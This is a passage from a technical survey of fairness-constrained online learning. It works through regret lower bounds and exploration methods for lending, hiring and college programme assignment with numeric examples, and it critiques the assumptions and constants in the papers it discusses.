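| Accept or reject everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both rules are good at lending, but one is fair only in the first population and the other only in the second. The unfair rule has a gap of 0.04, so the lender can use it at most a quarter of the time. Until the lender knows which population it faces, it has to behave in about the same way in both, so it can use each rule at most a quarter of the time. For at least half its decisions, it must use a rule that accepts everyone or one that rejects everyone. Its average error is then at least 0.37, compared with 0.23 for the fair rule, which is about 14 extra mistakes per 100 applicants.

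Each applicant's evidence about which population is the real one is proportional to the square of the difference between the repayment rates. The lender therefore needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the gap it has to stay below, so halving γ quadruples the wait. If γ = T^(−α), the number of rounds grows as T^(2α).

These two populations are much easier for a lender with a limit of 0.02. It could choose between the two rules by tossing a coin, which gives a gap of 0.02 and an error of 0.24 in both cases. To prove the lower bound for that limit, Bechavod and colleagues would use two populations twice as far apart.

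The bound holds even if the lender sees the outcome of every applicant, including the ones it rejects, so it does not depend on one-sided feedback. It arises because the lender must be fair in every round, before it can tell from the data which policies are fair.

The lower bound shows how the regret grows but not how large it is. The proof allows the lender's behaviour in the two populations to differ by at most one percentage point, and with a limit of 0.01 it covers only 0.03 of a round. If it allowed 25 points, the same reasoning would cover about 20 rounds. Both are far below the 10,000 rounds that the formula 1/γ² gives without constants.

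### When defaulters in one group are rare

The theorem assumes that would-be defaulters from each group make up a constant share of applicants. Bechavod and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is mild in the sense that the share does not shrink as T grows. The share can still be small, and the length of the first phase depends on it.

Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and a fifth of its members would default, so its defaulters are 2% of all applicants. Estimating a policy's false positive rate in group B to within 0.03, with 95% confidence, can take

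1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,070

of those defaulters. The lender would have to accept about 53,000 people to find them. If a fifth of all applicants would default, this means about 10,700 bad loans.

In the first row of the earlier table, where the excess is 0.032, the lender accepts everyone for 1,000 rounds. That would yield about 20 defaulters from group B and a margin of error of 0.22. Even 1,070 defaulters are enough only for a single policy chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lender would need about 8,100 defaulters, or roughly 400,000 acceptances, to estimate the rates of 1,000 rules at once with at most a 0.001 chance that any estimate is off by more than 0.03. Mixtures of those rules need no extra data because a mixture's rate is a weighted average of the rules' rates.

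The lender cannot speed this up by accepting everyone in group B while being selective in group A, because group B's false positive rate would then be 100%, far above group A's. To collect outcomes from the small group quickly, it has to lend just as freely to the large one.

### The constants in the proof

The √T regret comes with large constants. Bechavod and colleagues prove that a policy's true regret per round is at most twice its estimated regret plus an error term, which is

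1000 × ln(|H|²T²/δ) ÷ √t,

where |H| is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the largest δ that the theorem allows for that T, the logarithm is about 48. In the last round the error term is therefore 48, although no policy's regret per round can exceed 1. The term would fall below 1 only after 2.3 billion rounds. A run of that length also has a larger T inside the logarithm, which pushes the point back to about 4.2 billion.

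The minimum exploration probability is a more practical problem, since it determines what the lender actually does. The proof sets μ to

3.2 × ln(|H|²T³/δ) ÷ √t.

With the same numbers, μ is about 199/√t. It stays above one half for the first 158,000 rounds, so the lender must toss a coin for every applicant. In round one million, μ is still 0.2, and the lender decides 40% of applications by coin toss. In total, the lender would decide about 640,000 of the million applications this way. If the best fair policy makes mistakes on 20% of applicants, the coin tosses alone would produce a regret of about 190,000.

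Agarwal and colleagues' original algorithm explores much less because it takes the square root of the logarithm. With as many policies as in this example, its minimum probability in round one million would be about 0.6%. Half of the coin tosses are also of little use to a lender, because the algorithm explores accepting and rejecting equally, and a rejection reveals nothing that the lender didn't know.

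A lender could choose smaller constants. Worst-case proofs are usually pessimistic, and an algorithm with a hundredth of the exploration might work well, but the theorem would no longer apply to it. Experiments would help to settle this, but Bechavod and colleagues' paper has none. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, called it "a work in progress" for that reason. Another did not think the lack of experiments was a serious enough flaw to reject it, and expected the method to be a reasonable baseline for later work.

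Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, raise a more basic objection to the opening phase. They argue that a bank would be unlikely to adopt a strategy that takes huge losses in certain years to gather information.

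## What if the learner cannot afford to accept everyone at first?

A lender that starts by accepting everyone gets its bad loans all at once. In their experiments, Keswani and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns a lender 200 and a default costs it 500. With those figures, the lender with the fixed rule, which accepts 700 of its 2,000 applicants and sees 70 of them default, earns 91,000. If it accepted everyone, 1,000 borrowers would default and it would lose 300,000, more than three times its usual profit. Regret adds up losses without regard to when they happen, so it doesn't reflect the risk that a bank runs out of capital in its first year, before it can use what it learned.

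The learner can instead explore a little in every round, which requires a rule for choosing whom to explore and some limit on the resulting losses.

### A cap on the share of bad loans

Keswani and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the share of accepted people who have a bad outcome. If a repaid loan earns 200 and a default loses 500, as above, a lender breaks even when 28.6% of its borrowers default (200/700). A cap of 15% guarantees an average profit of at least 0.85 × 200 − 0.15 × 500 = 95 per loan.

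Their algorithm divides applicants into types, where a type is one combination of features and group. It counts a type as known once it has sampled that type enough. A round then goes like this:

1. The lender trains a classifier on the known types, reweighting the data to correct for how it was collected. The classifier must keep its share of bad loans below a limit α′ that is stricter than the overall cap α.
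2. Among applicants of known types, the lender accepts those the classifier accepts. Call their number n.
3. It accepts a random sample of applicants of unknown types. The size of this sample is n × (α − α′)/(1 − α).
4. It observes the outcomes and moves types it has now sampled enough into the known set.

The gap between α′ and α leaves room for exploration. In the example, 10% of the lender's 700 loans go bad. With a cap of 15%, it can make 700 × 0.05/0.85 ≈ 41 exploratory loans. Even if all 41 default, it has 111 bad loans out of 741, just under 15%, and loses 20,500 of its 91,000 profit. If each of the 41 applicants has a 27.5% chance of repaying, like the rejected applicants in group B, the expected cost is about 12,600.

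A lender whose classifier already uses the whole cap cannot explore. In the experiments, α′ starts at 0.075 and grows with the fifth root of the round number, so by the formula it reaches the cap of 0.15, and exploration stops, in round 32 of 40.

The lender can sample the unknown types evenly, or favour applicants the classifier rates highly, assuming that a high credit score means something similar in every group. Keswani and colleagues also propose a "fair" version, which multiplies each applicant's sampling weight by their group's share of the unknown applicants. This seems to work against its purpose when the group is small. A group that makes up 10% of the unknown applicants would get 10% of an even sample, but if the classifier rates both groups alike, the extra weight cuts that to about 1% (0.1 × 0.1 against 0.9 × 0.9). Keswani and colleagues also mention dividing by the group's share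 of all applicants instead, which gives small groups more weight.

### What the guarantees require

Keswani and colleagues prove that the cap holds in any given round with high probability, up to a small error. The proof assumes that the lender's old policy already meets the cap and accepts at least some fixed share of applicants, and that each round brings enough applicants. The number required grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of features, group and outcome. With 100 combinations, an error parameter of 0.05 and otherwise moderate settings, the formula in the proof requires about 16 billion applicants per round, while the larger experiment had about 6,300.

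The published pseudocode also has a gap at the start. It treats every type as unknown in round one, so it accepts nobody, which makes its proportional exploration budget zero. The stated assumptions suggest the lender is meant to follow its old policy at first.

The next guarantee is that, if the lender trains a separate classifier for each group, each new classifier should get at least as much utility from every group as any earlier one, again up to a small error. Utility is whatever the lender is maximising, measured only on the types known at the time. The proof assumes that an earlier classifier still meets the limit after new types become known, which need not be true. Suppose the limit on known types is 15% and one known type defaults exactly that often. Then a second type becomes known, which is equally common and defaults 20% of the time. An old classifier that accepts both earns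 95 per loan on the first type and 60 on the second, but 17.5% of its loans default. The new classifier has to reject the second type to meet the limit, so it earns less from the group.

The classifier's utility converges to that of the best classifier that satisfies the cap. How long this takes depends on the smallest expected share of the exploration sample for any type. If the lender samples 100 types evenly, that share is 1% and the bound is 100 rounds, or about eight years if rounds are monthly. The analysis also assumes that the lender sees every outcome before the next round starts, although a loan can take years to default.

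### The cap in experiments

Keswani and colleagues tested the algorithm on census records of about 251,000 Californians, 7% of them Black, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for creditworthiness. They also tested it on the German Credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, so each round drew 500 of them with replacement and the same applicants kept reappearing. The starting records in both tests were biased towards people with good outcomes.

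The rival methods included the randomised policies of Kilbertus and colleagues and a method by Rateike and co-authors that first learns an unbiased representation of the data. They also included the 2022 version of a method that Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) later extended in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. The table gives average revenue per round in thousands, the share of bad loans and the gap in true positive rates.

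| | Census: revenue | Census: bad loans | Census: gap by race | German: revenue | German: bad loans | German: gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 0.06 | 8.8 | 11% | 0.06 |
| The same, without fairness rules | 71.5 | 15% | 0.08 | 6.4 | 11% | 0.08 |
| Fair classifier that never explores | 71.1 | 14% | 0.11 | 8.7 | 13% | 0.06 |
| Classifier trained on unbiased data | 75.7 | 14% | 0.12 | 9.7 | 15% | 0.15 |
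| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 0.09 | 9.7 | 24% | 0.09 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 version | −14.7 | 35% | 0.12 | −1.7 | 29% | 0.06 |
| Rateike and co-authors | −17.2 | 12% | 0.02 | 2.2 | 25% | 0.05 |

The cap held, and the algorithm came close to the classifier trained on unbiased data, which a lender in this position could not have. The evidence that exploration itself helped is weaker. On the census data, the fair classifier that never explores earned only 3,000 less per round than the exploring algorithm, whose reported standard error was about 12,000. On the German data, the two were about equal. When the researchers grouped the census data by gender instead, the classifier that never explores had the smaller gap, 0.03 against 0.08, though it earned less.

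The Rateike method lost money on the census data even though only 12% of its loans went bad on average. Keswani and colleagues attribute the loss to the many defaulters it accepted in the early rounds, which is the same problem as accepting everyone at first. The method in Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it sets cutoffs to minimise the number of wrong decisions, while in this test a default loses two and a half times as much as a repaid loan earns. A cap on bad loans can also reduce earnings. On the German data, the Kilbertus policy had far more bad loans than the cap allows and still earned more, because loans remain profitable up to a default rate of 28.6%.

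### A band below the cutoff

Yang and colleagues explore only among applicants who just miss the cutoff. They reason that a mistake is likely to cause a larger loss when the applicant is further below it.

In this model, each applicant has a single score. For each group, the lender keeps an estimate of how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default. It then sets the group's cutoff to minimise mistakes, and a fairness constraint can restrict its choice. The lender knows the shape of each distribution but has to estimate one number, such as the average. These estimates start out wrong, perhaps because the records are old and average credit scores have risen since.

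If the lender uses only the people above its cutoff, the defaulters it sees have unusually high scores, so it overestimates the average score of all defaulters. Yang and colleagues prove this for a lender that does not correct for the missing scores. A lender that knew the shape of the score distribution could correct for them and estimate the average from accepted people alone, but a slight error about the shape could make the estimate inaccurate. One reason to explore is that the lender should not rely so heavily on its assumptions about the shape.

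In this example of the band, the scores of a group's defaulters follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The lender believes their average score is 600, but it is 620. The cutoff is 650.

1. The lender sets the lower edge of the band so that, by its own estimate, half of the defaulters in the band score below 600. The edge is therefore 550.
2. It accepts everyone at 650 or above, and each applicant between 550 and 650 with probability ε. It rejects everyone below 550.
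3. It looks at the defaulters it accepted from the band. If the estimate were right, about half would have scores below 600. Because the true average is higher, only about 41% do, and the lender moves its estimate up to the median it observed, which will be around 608.
4. It recalculates the cutoff and the band, and repeats the process.

When the estimate is right, equal numbers fall on each side of it and it stops moving. The lender can narrow the band by using a reference point higher than the average. With the 60th percentile of the defaulters' scores, the lower edge in step 1 would be about 582.

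Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the distributions have a single peak, ε is above zero in every round, and the cutoff always lies between the reference points for defaulters and repayers. The method relies heavily on the assumption of one unknown number. If the people below the band did not fit the assumed curve, the lender would never find out. An appendix extends the method to bell curves whose average and spread are both unknown.

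### Fairness constraints can slow the learning

In this algorithm, a fairness constraint that lowers a group's cutoff makes the lender learn about the group more slowly, even though more of its members get loans. If the cutoff in the example drops from 650 to 630, the rule in step 1 raises the band's lower edge from 550 to 570. By the lender's estimate, the band then contains 45% of the group's defaulters instead of 68%. The lender sees more outcomes above the cutoff, but the algorithm keeps only a fraction ε of them for the update, so that they don't outweigh those from the band. Yang and colleagues prove that the group's estimates improve more slowly in this case, and that they improve faster when a constraint raises the cutoff. This seems to be a result about their update rule rather than about fairness constraints in general.

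The constraint applies only to the cutoffs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration itself may favour one group over another.

In tests on synthetic data, exploring only within a band below the cutoff corrected the estimates more slowly than random exploration without a lower edge, and led to more wrong decisions overall. It did better only when the researchers weighted each mistake by a factor that grows exponentially with the applicant's distance from the cutoff. The value of a band therefore depends on how steeply losses rise below the cutoff. On three real data sets, including FICO scores, the method improved both accuracy and equal opportunity. On an older census data set, it did not fully correct the estimate for non-white people with high incomes, because there were only 1,080 of them. Combining several features into a single score also reduced performance by about 5%.

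### Small loans as cheap tests

A learner can also lower the cost of exploring by offering something smaller first. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a micro-loan before a large loan and an internship before a permanent job. But some people who would default on the large loan will repay the small one, with a probability that Yang and colleagues call γ, and the lender then records them as good.

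Of the forty rejected group B applicants who receive random loans, 11 would repay and 29 would default. With small loans and γ = 0.5, about half of the 29 would repay too. The lender would record 25 or 26 good outcomes out of 40 and conclude that about 64% of the rejected applicants are creditworthy, when the true figure is 27.5%. A lender that knew γ could correct this by doubling the number of failures it saw, but the estimate would be noisier.

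Yang and colleagues compare small and full-sized test loans in a model with two periods, where the lender explores only in the first. They prove that, with bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, full-sized loans lead to a better cutoff in the second period. Small loans still cost less in total if

(1 − N₂/N₁) × (D × d − G × g) ≥ S × (1 − γ) × d,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, d and g are the shares who would default and repay, D is the loss on a full-sized default, G is the loss from turning away a good applicant, and S is the loss on a small default. With D = 500, G = 200, S = 50, γ = 0.5 and equal shares of good and bad applicants, the condition becomes (1 − N₂/N₁) × 150 ≥ 12.5. It holds only if the second period has at most 92% as many applicants as the first. A lender that expects to use its new cutoff for years gets no support from this theorem,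 and accurate outcomes are worth more to it anyway.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Neither of these methods has been tested on real applicants, but *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses real hiring decisions and outcomes. Its data cover 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the firm hired about one in ten of those it interviewed.

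Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the 2016 and 2017 applications and had them choose whom to interview from those that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. Both predict the chance that the firm would hire an applicant after an interview, using a logistic model. The greedy one picks the people with the highest predictions. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, and is an example of an upper confidence bound algorithm, which judges each option by the most optimistic value that the data make plausible. An applicant's score is

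predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − m)),

where x is the applicant's features, m is the average of the features, and V adds up (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over the people in the training data. The bonus is large for people whose features are rare in those data.

In an example with a single yes-or-no feature, 100 of 2,000 people in the training data have the feature. An applicant with it gets a bonus of 0.19, and one without it gets 0.01. If 400 of 8,000 people had it, the larger bonus would be about 0.10. The algorithm includes race and gender among its features but has no fairness constraint or diversity target.

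Both algorithms selected as many people to interview as the recruiters had. The table shows whom they selected and Li and colleagues' estimates of how many the firm would have hired.

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018–19 | 13% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters' choices | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4% | 41% | 32% |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24% | 38% | 27% |

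The greedy algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, and the bonus more than doubled it with a modest loss in hires. When the algorithm with the bonus could not see race, ethnicity or gender, the share was still 14%. Hiding these traits mainly raised the share of Asian interviewees, from 43% to 63%, because being Asian, a common feature, no longer lowered the bonus.

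Li and colleagues also tried adding quotas to the greedy algorithm, so that its choices matched the mix of applicants. Its hiring rate fell to about 10%, which they attribute to having to fill each group's places within every 100 applicants, whether or not strong candidates had applied. The size of the fall is puzzling, because the quotas raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 4% to about 19%, and even if the firm had hired none of those extra interviewees, the rate would have dropped only to about 27%. Most of the loss must have another cause, perhaps the way the quotas worked for the other groups.

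### Outcomes the firm never saw

The algorithms chose many people whom the firm had not interviewed, so Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate what would have happened if it had.

One approach was to look only at people the firm had interviewed. The researchers built a model of the recruiters' choices and compared its top picks with each algorithm's. The firm had hired about 17% of the interviewees whom only the algorithm ranked in the top half, and about 7% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there.

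The figures in the table come from inverse propensity weighting, which assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced the decisions. This is plausible here because recruiters saw only the online application. The firm assigned applicants to screeners more or less at random, so Li and colleagues could check the assumption by comparing strict and lenient screeners. If screeners had been using unrecorded information well, the strict ones' interviewees should have done better than the lenient ones', but they did not.

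The last method used the same differences in strictness to study borderline applicants, those who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. The firm hired 8.5% of those whom the algorithm with the bonus scored above the median, and 6.3% of the rest. That difference is well within the margin of error, and far smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%. The results don't conflict, because borderline applicants are a different group from an algorithm's top choices, but the largest claims depend on the weighting.

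The algorithms were also able to learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. If the algorithm with the bonus picked 50 theatre majors and the firm had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. Its uncertainty therefore fell more slowly than it would have in real use, which probably kept the bonuses for unusual applicants high for longer. The gain in diversity could shrink as data accumulate, and Li and colleagues say it would not last if those applicants turned out to be weaker.

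Their estimates are noisy, but they suggest that the greedy algorithm's choices got worse over the 16 months while those of the algorithm with the bonus held steady, so that by the end the two were equally good. Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the working-paper version, reports that exploring algorithms also learned more effectively in simulations in which applicants' quality changed over time.

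### Whom each method explores

| | Explores | Does not explore | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | A random sample of applicants of unknown types | Known types that the classifier rejects | The old policy meets the cap, and every type has many applicants |
| Yang and colleagues | A random sample just below each group's cutoff | Anyone below the band | Score curves have one peak and one unknown number |
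| Li and colleagues | Applicants with unusual features and promising estimates | Applicants with common features and low estimates | Hiring chances follow a logistic formula |

Suppose that in the group the lender wrongly shut out after ten loans, seven borrowers repaid, so the lender estimates a repayment rate of 70% when it needs 80%. An uncertainty bonus of 1.96 × √(1/10), or 0.62, would keep the group well above 80%. The bonus does not drop below 0.10 until the lender has made about 384 loans to the group, and by then it would almost certainly know that the true rate is about 85%. Under the cap, if ten loans are enough to make a type known, the classifier rejects the group for good, because known types never become unknown again. The band would help if enough of the group's members had scores just below the cutoff.

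The bonus involves no random draw, so the records it produces cannot later support inverse propensity weighting, a drawback the other two methods mostly avoid.

None of the three methods limits the disparity that exploration adds. The lender with a budget of 41 exploratory loans could shrink or widen the gap between groups, depending on who receives them. It currently accepts 12.5% of the would-be defaulters in group A and 3.3% of those in group B, a gap of about 9 percentage points. If all 41 loans went to group B's rejected applicants, about 30 of them would default. The lender would then be accepting 8.3% of group B's would-be defaulters, and the gap would shrink to about 4 points. If the loans went to group A's rejected applicants instead, about 29 would default and the gap would grow to about 16 points.

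## What if good decisions reveal nothing about fairness?

A lender who approves someone just below the cut-off expects to lose only a little and learns whether that person repays. Some problems allow no such experiment, because good decisions produce the same results whether or not they are fair. A learner can then find out whether they are fair only by making plainly bad decisions.

### Paying full price for every test

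Suppose each informative decision costs 1. As with a lender that accepts everyone for n rounds and then stops learning, n tests cost n and the error they leave costs about T/√n over the run, so the total is

n + T/√n.

The derivative, 1 − T/(2n^(3/2)), is zero at n = (T/2)^(2/3).

| Rounds T | Best n | Total cost | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 877 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 18,900 | 1,000 |
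| 100,000,000 | 135,700 | 407,200 | 10,000 |

An ordinary bandit learner does better because, when it needs many tests, each one adds little regret. Finding out which of two options is better by a small amount Δ takes about 1/Δ² tests. Each test chooses an option that is at most Δ worse, so the tests add about 1/Δ regret in total. Choosing the wrong option for all T rounds adds ΔT. The two amounts are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where each is √T. If every test adds a regret of 1 however small Δ is, the tests add 1/Δ² in total, and the two amounts are equal at Δ = T^(−1/3), where each is T^(2/3).

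Partial monitoring is the general theory of learners whose feedback is not simply the loss of the decision they made. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed a proof that when there are finitely many decisions and outcomes, regret can follow only four rates: zero, √T, T^(2/3) or T. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025), the rate is √T if the learner can compare any two decisions using only decisions at least as good as those two. The rate is T^(2/3) if the learner has to use worse ones, and T if no decisions allow the comparison. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls these problems easy, hard and hopeless, respectively. Apple tasting is easy because accepting reveals the outcome and is one of the two decisions being compared.

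### Changing one fact about a person

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's outcome would have been much the same if a protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) was the first work to impose this on a bandit learner. Its method restricts the learner to policies that it can already show to be fair. Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, thought this would be hard to do before seeing any outcomes. Their method lets the learner violate the constraint while it learns, and bounds the total violation.

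Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, study the same kind of model. Imagine a college that chooses a support programme for each new student and later sees whether the student passes:

1. A student arrives with features x. For each programme a, the college has a list of numbers φ(x, a) describing this student on that programme. It also has φ′(x, a), which describes the same student with their sex changed, along with anything else that would have changed as a result.
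2. The college chooses a programme.
3. The student passes with probability r(x, a) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ(x, a)·θ)), where θ is a list of weights that the college doesn't know.

The chance that the counterfactual student would pass, r′(x, a), follows the same formula with φ′ in place of φ. A programme is fair for a student if |r(x, a) − r′(x, a)| ≤ γ. The college sees only the results of real students, so it never observes r′ and must work it out from θ. Regret compares the college's choices with the best fair programme for each student, and the violation is a positive total.

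The constraint holds the decision fixed and compares outcomes, which makes it a poor fit for lending. If a rejected applicant's outcome counts as zero, rejection always counts as perfectly fair, because the outcome would also have been zero had the applicant been of the other sex. A lender could reject every woman without breaking the constraint, though the lender's regret would be high.

### A college with no men

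Huh and colleagues prove that without some condition on the data, no learner can succeed at this. Their example has one type of student and two programmes. To make it concrete, suppose that all the students are women, that 75% pass on programme 1 and 50% on programme 2, and that γ is 0.125. Men would pass programme 2 at the same rate as women. On programme 1 there are two possibilities:

| | Men's pass rate on programme 1 | Programme 1: regret, violation | Programme 2: regret, violation |
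|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 75% | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| Second world | 12.5% | −0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the first world, both programmes are fair and the college should always use programme 1. In the second, programme 1 has a gap of 0.625, which is 0.5 above the tolerance, and the college should never use it. The college sees the same results in both worlds, so any method it follows will put the same average number of women, m, on programme 1 in both. The regret in the first world is then (T − m)/4 and the violation in the second is m/2. The larger of these is smallest when m = T/3, where both equal T/6. With a million students, the college has to risk about 167,000 units of either regret or violation.

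This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, which guarantees that regret and violation both grow only as √T. The college with no men seems to meet all the paper's stated assumptions. The proof treats errors about counterfactual students as if they shrank as fast as errors about real ones, because the features of both belong to the same space. But teaching more women on programme 1 reduces only the errors about women. Chen and colleagues also used a signed total for the violation, but the same arithmetic then shows that at least one of regret and violation is T/7 or more. Their theorem therefore needs a further condition.

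Huh and colleagues add a condition called coverage. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, over all students and programmes, to be above zero, so that assigning programmes uniformly at random would eventually reveal every weight in θ. In the example, coverage fails because the weight that determines how men would do on programme 1 has no effect on any real student. Admitting some men would fix this. Coverage is weaker than the covariate diversity that a greedy learner needs, because it concerns what the college would see under random assignment rather than what it sees from its preferred choices.

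### Three programmes

Even with coverage, Huh and colleagues prove that regret and violation together must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) on some problems. The proof uses three actions. H has the highest reward but may be unfair. S and E are always fair, but S has a slightly lower reward than H and E a much lower one. Only E provides evidence about H. The numbers below come from their formulas with one choice of settings and a tolerance of 0.0125. The cost of an action is its regret plus its violation.

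| | H | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 49.7% | about 27% |
| Gap in first world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in second world | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per use in first world | 0 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| Cost per use in second world | 0.010 | 0 | 0.23 |

The worlds differ in one weight, which is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. This weight raises the counterfactual pass rate on H, which the college can't see, but it also affects how real students do on E. There are two equally common kinds of student. In the first world, 26.9% of each kind pass on E, while in the second, 28.3% of one kind and 25.5% of the other pass. The college can therefore find out whether H is fair by comparing the two kinds of student on E, even though E is fair in both worlds.

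To tell the worlds apart, the college must put roughly 2,000 students on E, losing about 460 in total. If it always chose S instead, it would lose about 2,700 over a million students in the first world, so exploring is worthwhile. But if the weight in the second world is 0.05, the difference is half as large and takes four times as many students to detect. The college then loses about 1,800 by exploring and about 1,400 by choosing S for everyone, so near this weight it loses a lot either way. Over a longer run, the worst weight is smaller and the unavoidable loss grows as T^(2/3).

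Unlike the earlier lower bound for equal false positive rates, this one depends on the learner not seeing the outcomes of decisions it didn't make. If each student's record included those outcomes, the college could test H while using it.

The bound also grows with V, the variance of the least certain pass rate or gap when the college estimates it from a single randomly assigned student. With d features and K actions, the rate is

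(V × min(log K, d))^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The constants in the proof are small. For the three programmes in the table, the bound is only about 230 for a million students, and it doesn't exceed √T until there are about 7 billion students.

The proof works because H and S provide no information about fairness. *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2026) avoids this by assuming, as Huh and colleagues describe it, that each action on its own covers every weight. The learner can then also find out whether the best programme is fair by choosing it. A closely related abstract, *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*, reports regret close to what a learner could achieve with no fairness constraint. Assuming that each action covers every weight is strong for a college, because every programme would need a sufficiently varied intake.

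### Learning by random assignment

Huh and colleagues' algorithm matches their lower bound apart from logarithms. It has two stages:

1. For the first m students, the college assigns programmes uniformly at random. It then estimates θ from their results.
2. For each later student, it calculates a range of plausible pass rates and a range of plausible gaps for every programme. It discards a programme only if the whole range of gaps is outside the tolerance. Among the rest, it picks the programme with the highest plausible pass rate.

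The second stage allows any programme whose range of plausible gaps includes a value within the tolerance, so the college will sometimes use an unfair one. The range also includes the true gap, so the violation can't be larger than the width of the range. Regret has a similar limit. Both limits shrink as 1/√m, which gives the n + T/√n calculation again.

Choosing the best m requires knowing V, so they also give a version that sets m itself. After n random assignments, it checks whether the widest range for the current student is at most n/T. If so, it picks a programme as in the second stage. Even if the loss for each of the T students were n/T, the total would be n, which is no more than it has already lost by exploring. If the range is wider, it aims to double the number of random assignments and re-estimates θ. It leaves the student who triggered the extra exploration out of the new estimate,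 because including the hardest cases would skew the data.

The guarantee has a constant of 1,024 in front of the error term. With 95% confidence and V = 2, roughly its value for the three programmes above, the formula for m gives about 3.8 million random assignments for a run of one million. The experiments used a much less conservative version, which multiplied the ranges by 0.01 where the theorem uses 11.

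In those simulations of 10,000 rounds, both versions of the algorithm had lower violations than the rival learners, including Chen and colleagues' 2025 method, though some rivals had negative regret. The version with a fixed m calculated V from the true weights and all the future cases, which no real learner could do. One of the two simulations was also fairly easy, because on average 18 of the 20 actions were fair.

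### An examiner who favours one group

In the college's problem the outcomes are accurate but incomplete. In Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, the outcomes themselves are biased. A firm chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of candidate types and sees only an examiner's score:

score = x·w + zω + noise.

The vector x lists the candidate's features, w holds the unknown weights, and x·w is the candidate's true value. The group z is 1 or −1, and ω is the examiner's unknown bias. If ω is 0.1, the examiner's scores are on average 0.1 too high for group 1 and 0.1 too low for group −1. There is no separate limit on disparity. Regret is measured in true value, so a firm that trusts a prejudiced examiner incurs regret whenever the lowered scores lead it to pass over the best candidate.

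The bias does not affect comparisons within a group, since it adds the same amount to every score. Comparing the best candidates from the two groups isn't enough to reveal it either, because a difference in scores could come from the examiner or from the candidates' features. The following example is a case of Gaucher and colleagues' lower-bound construction, set up for a million rounds:

| Candidate | Features | Group | True value, first world | True value, second world | Average score, first world | Average score, second world |
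|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

A is the best choice in the first world and B in the second. However often the firm chooses A and B, their scores look the same in both worlds. C has a true value of zero, so its score consists only of bias and noise, like the grade on a blank exam paper.

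The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so after 10,000 scores for C, the average has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the difference between the worlds. The firm loses about 5,000 to get even this weak evidence, because each choice of C loses about half a unit of value. If the firm never chooses C and guesses wrong between A and B, it loses 10,000. Without C, the problem would be hopeless, because the firm would lose at least 5,000 in at least one of the worlds, and that loss grows in proportion to T.

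### Estimating the bias as cheaply as possible

Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm, Fair Phased Elimination, works in phases and halves the error it will tolerate, ε, each time. In each phase, the firm does the following:

1. Within each group, it samples the remaining candidates until it knows their average scores to within ε, then drops those that score more than 3ε below the best in their group.
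2. It finds the mix of candidates that would measure the bias to within ε at the lowest cost in true value. The mix can include candidates it has already dropped, such as C.
3. If ε is now so small that measuring the bias would cost more than it is worth, the firm stops exploring and uses the candidate who looks best on the estimates so far. The limit is about (κ log T/T)^(1/3), where κ is the estimated cost of measuring the bias with a variance of 1.
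4. Otherwise it samples that mix and corrects the scores. If the best candidate in one group is then ahead of the best in the other by at least 4ε, it drops the other group and carries on as an ordinary bandit learner.

The regret is at most of order κ*^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3), where κ* is the smallest variance, per score, that the firm can achieve in estimating the bias by choosing the best mix of candidates. The bound for the general method in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of features. The lower bound has the same form without the logarithm, but its constant is small. For the table above, the lower bound is about 460.

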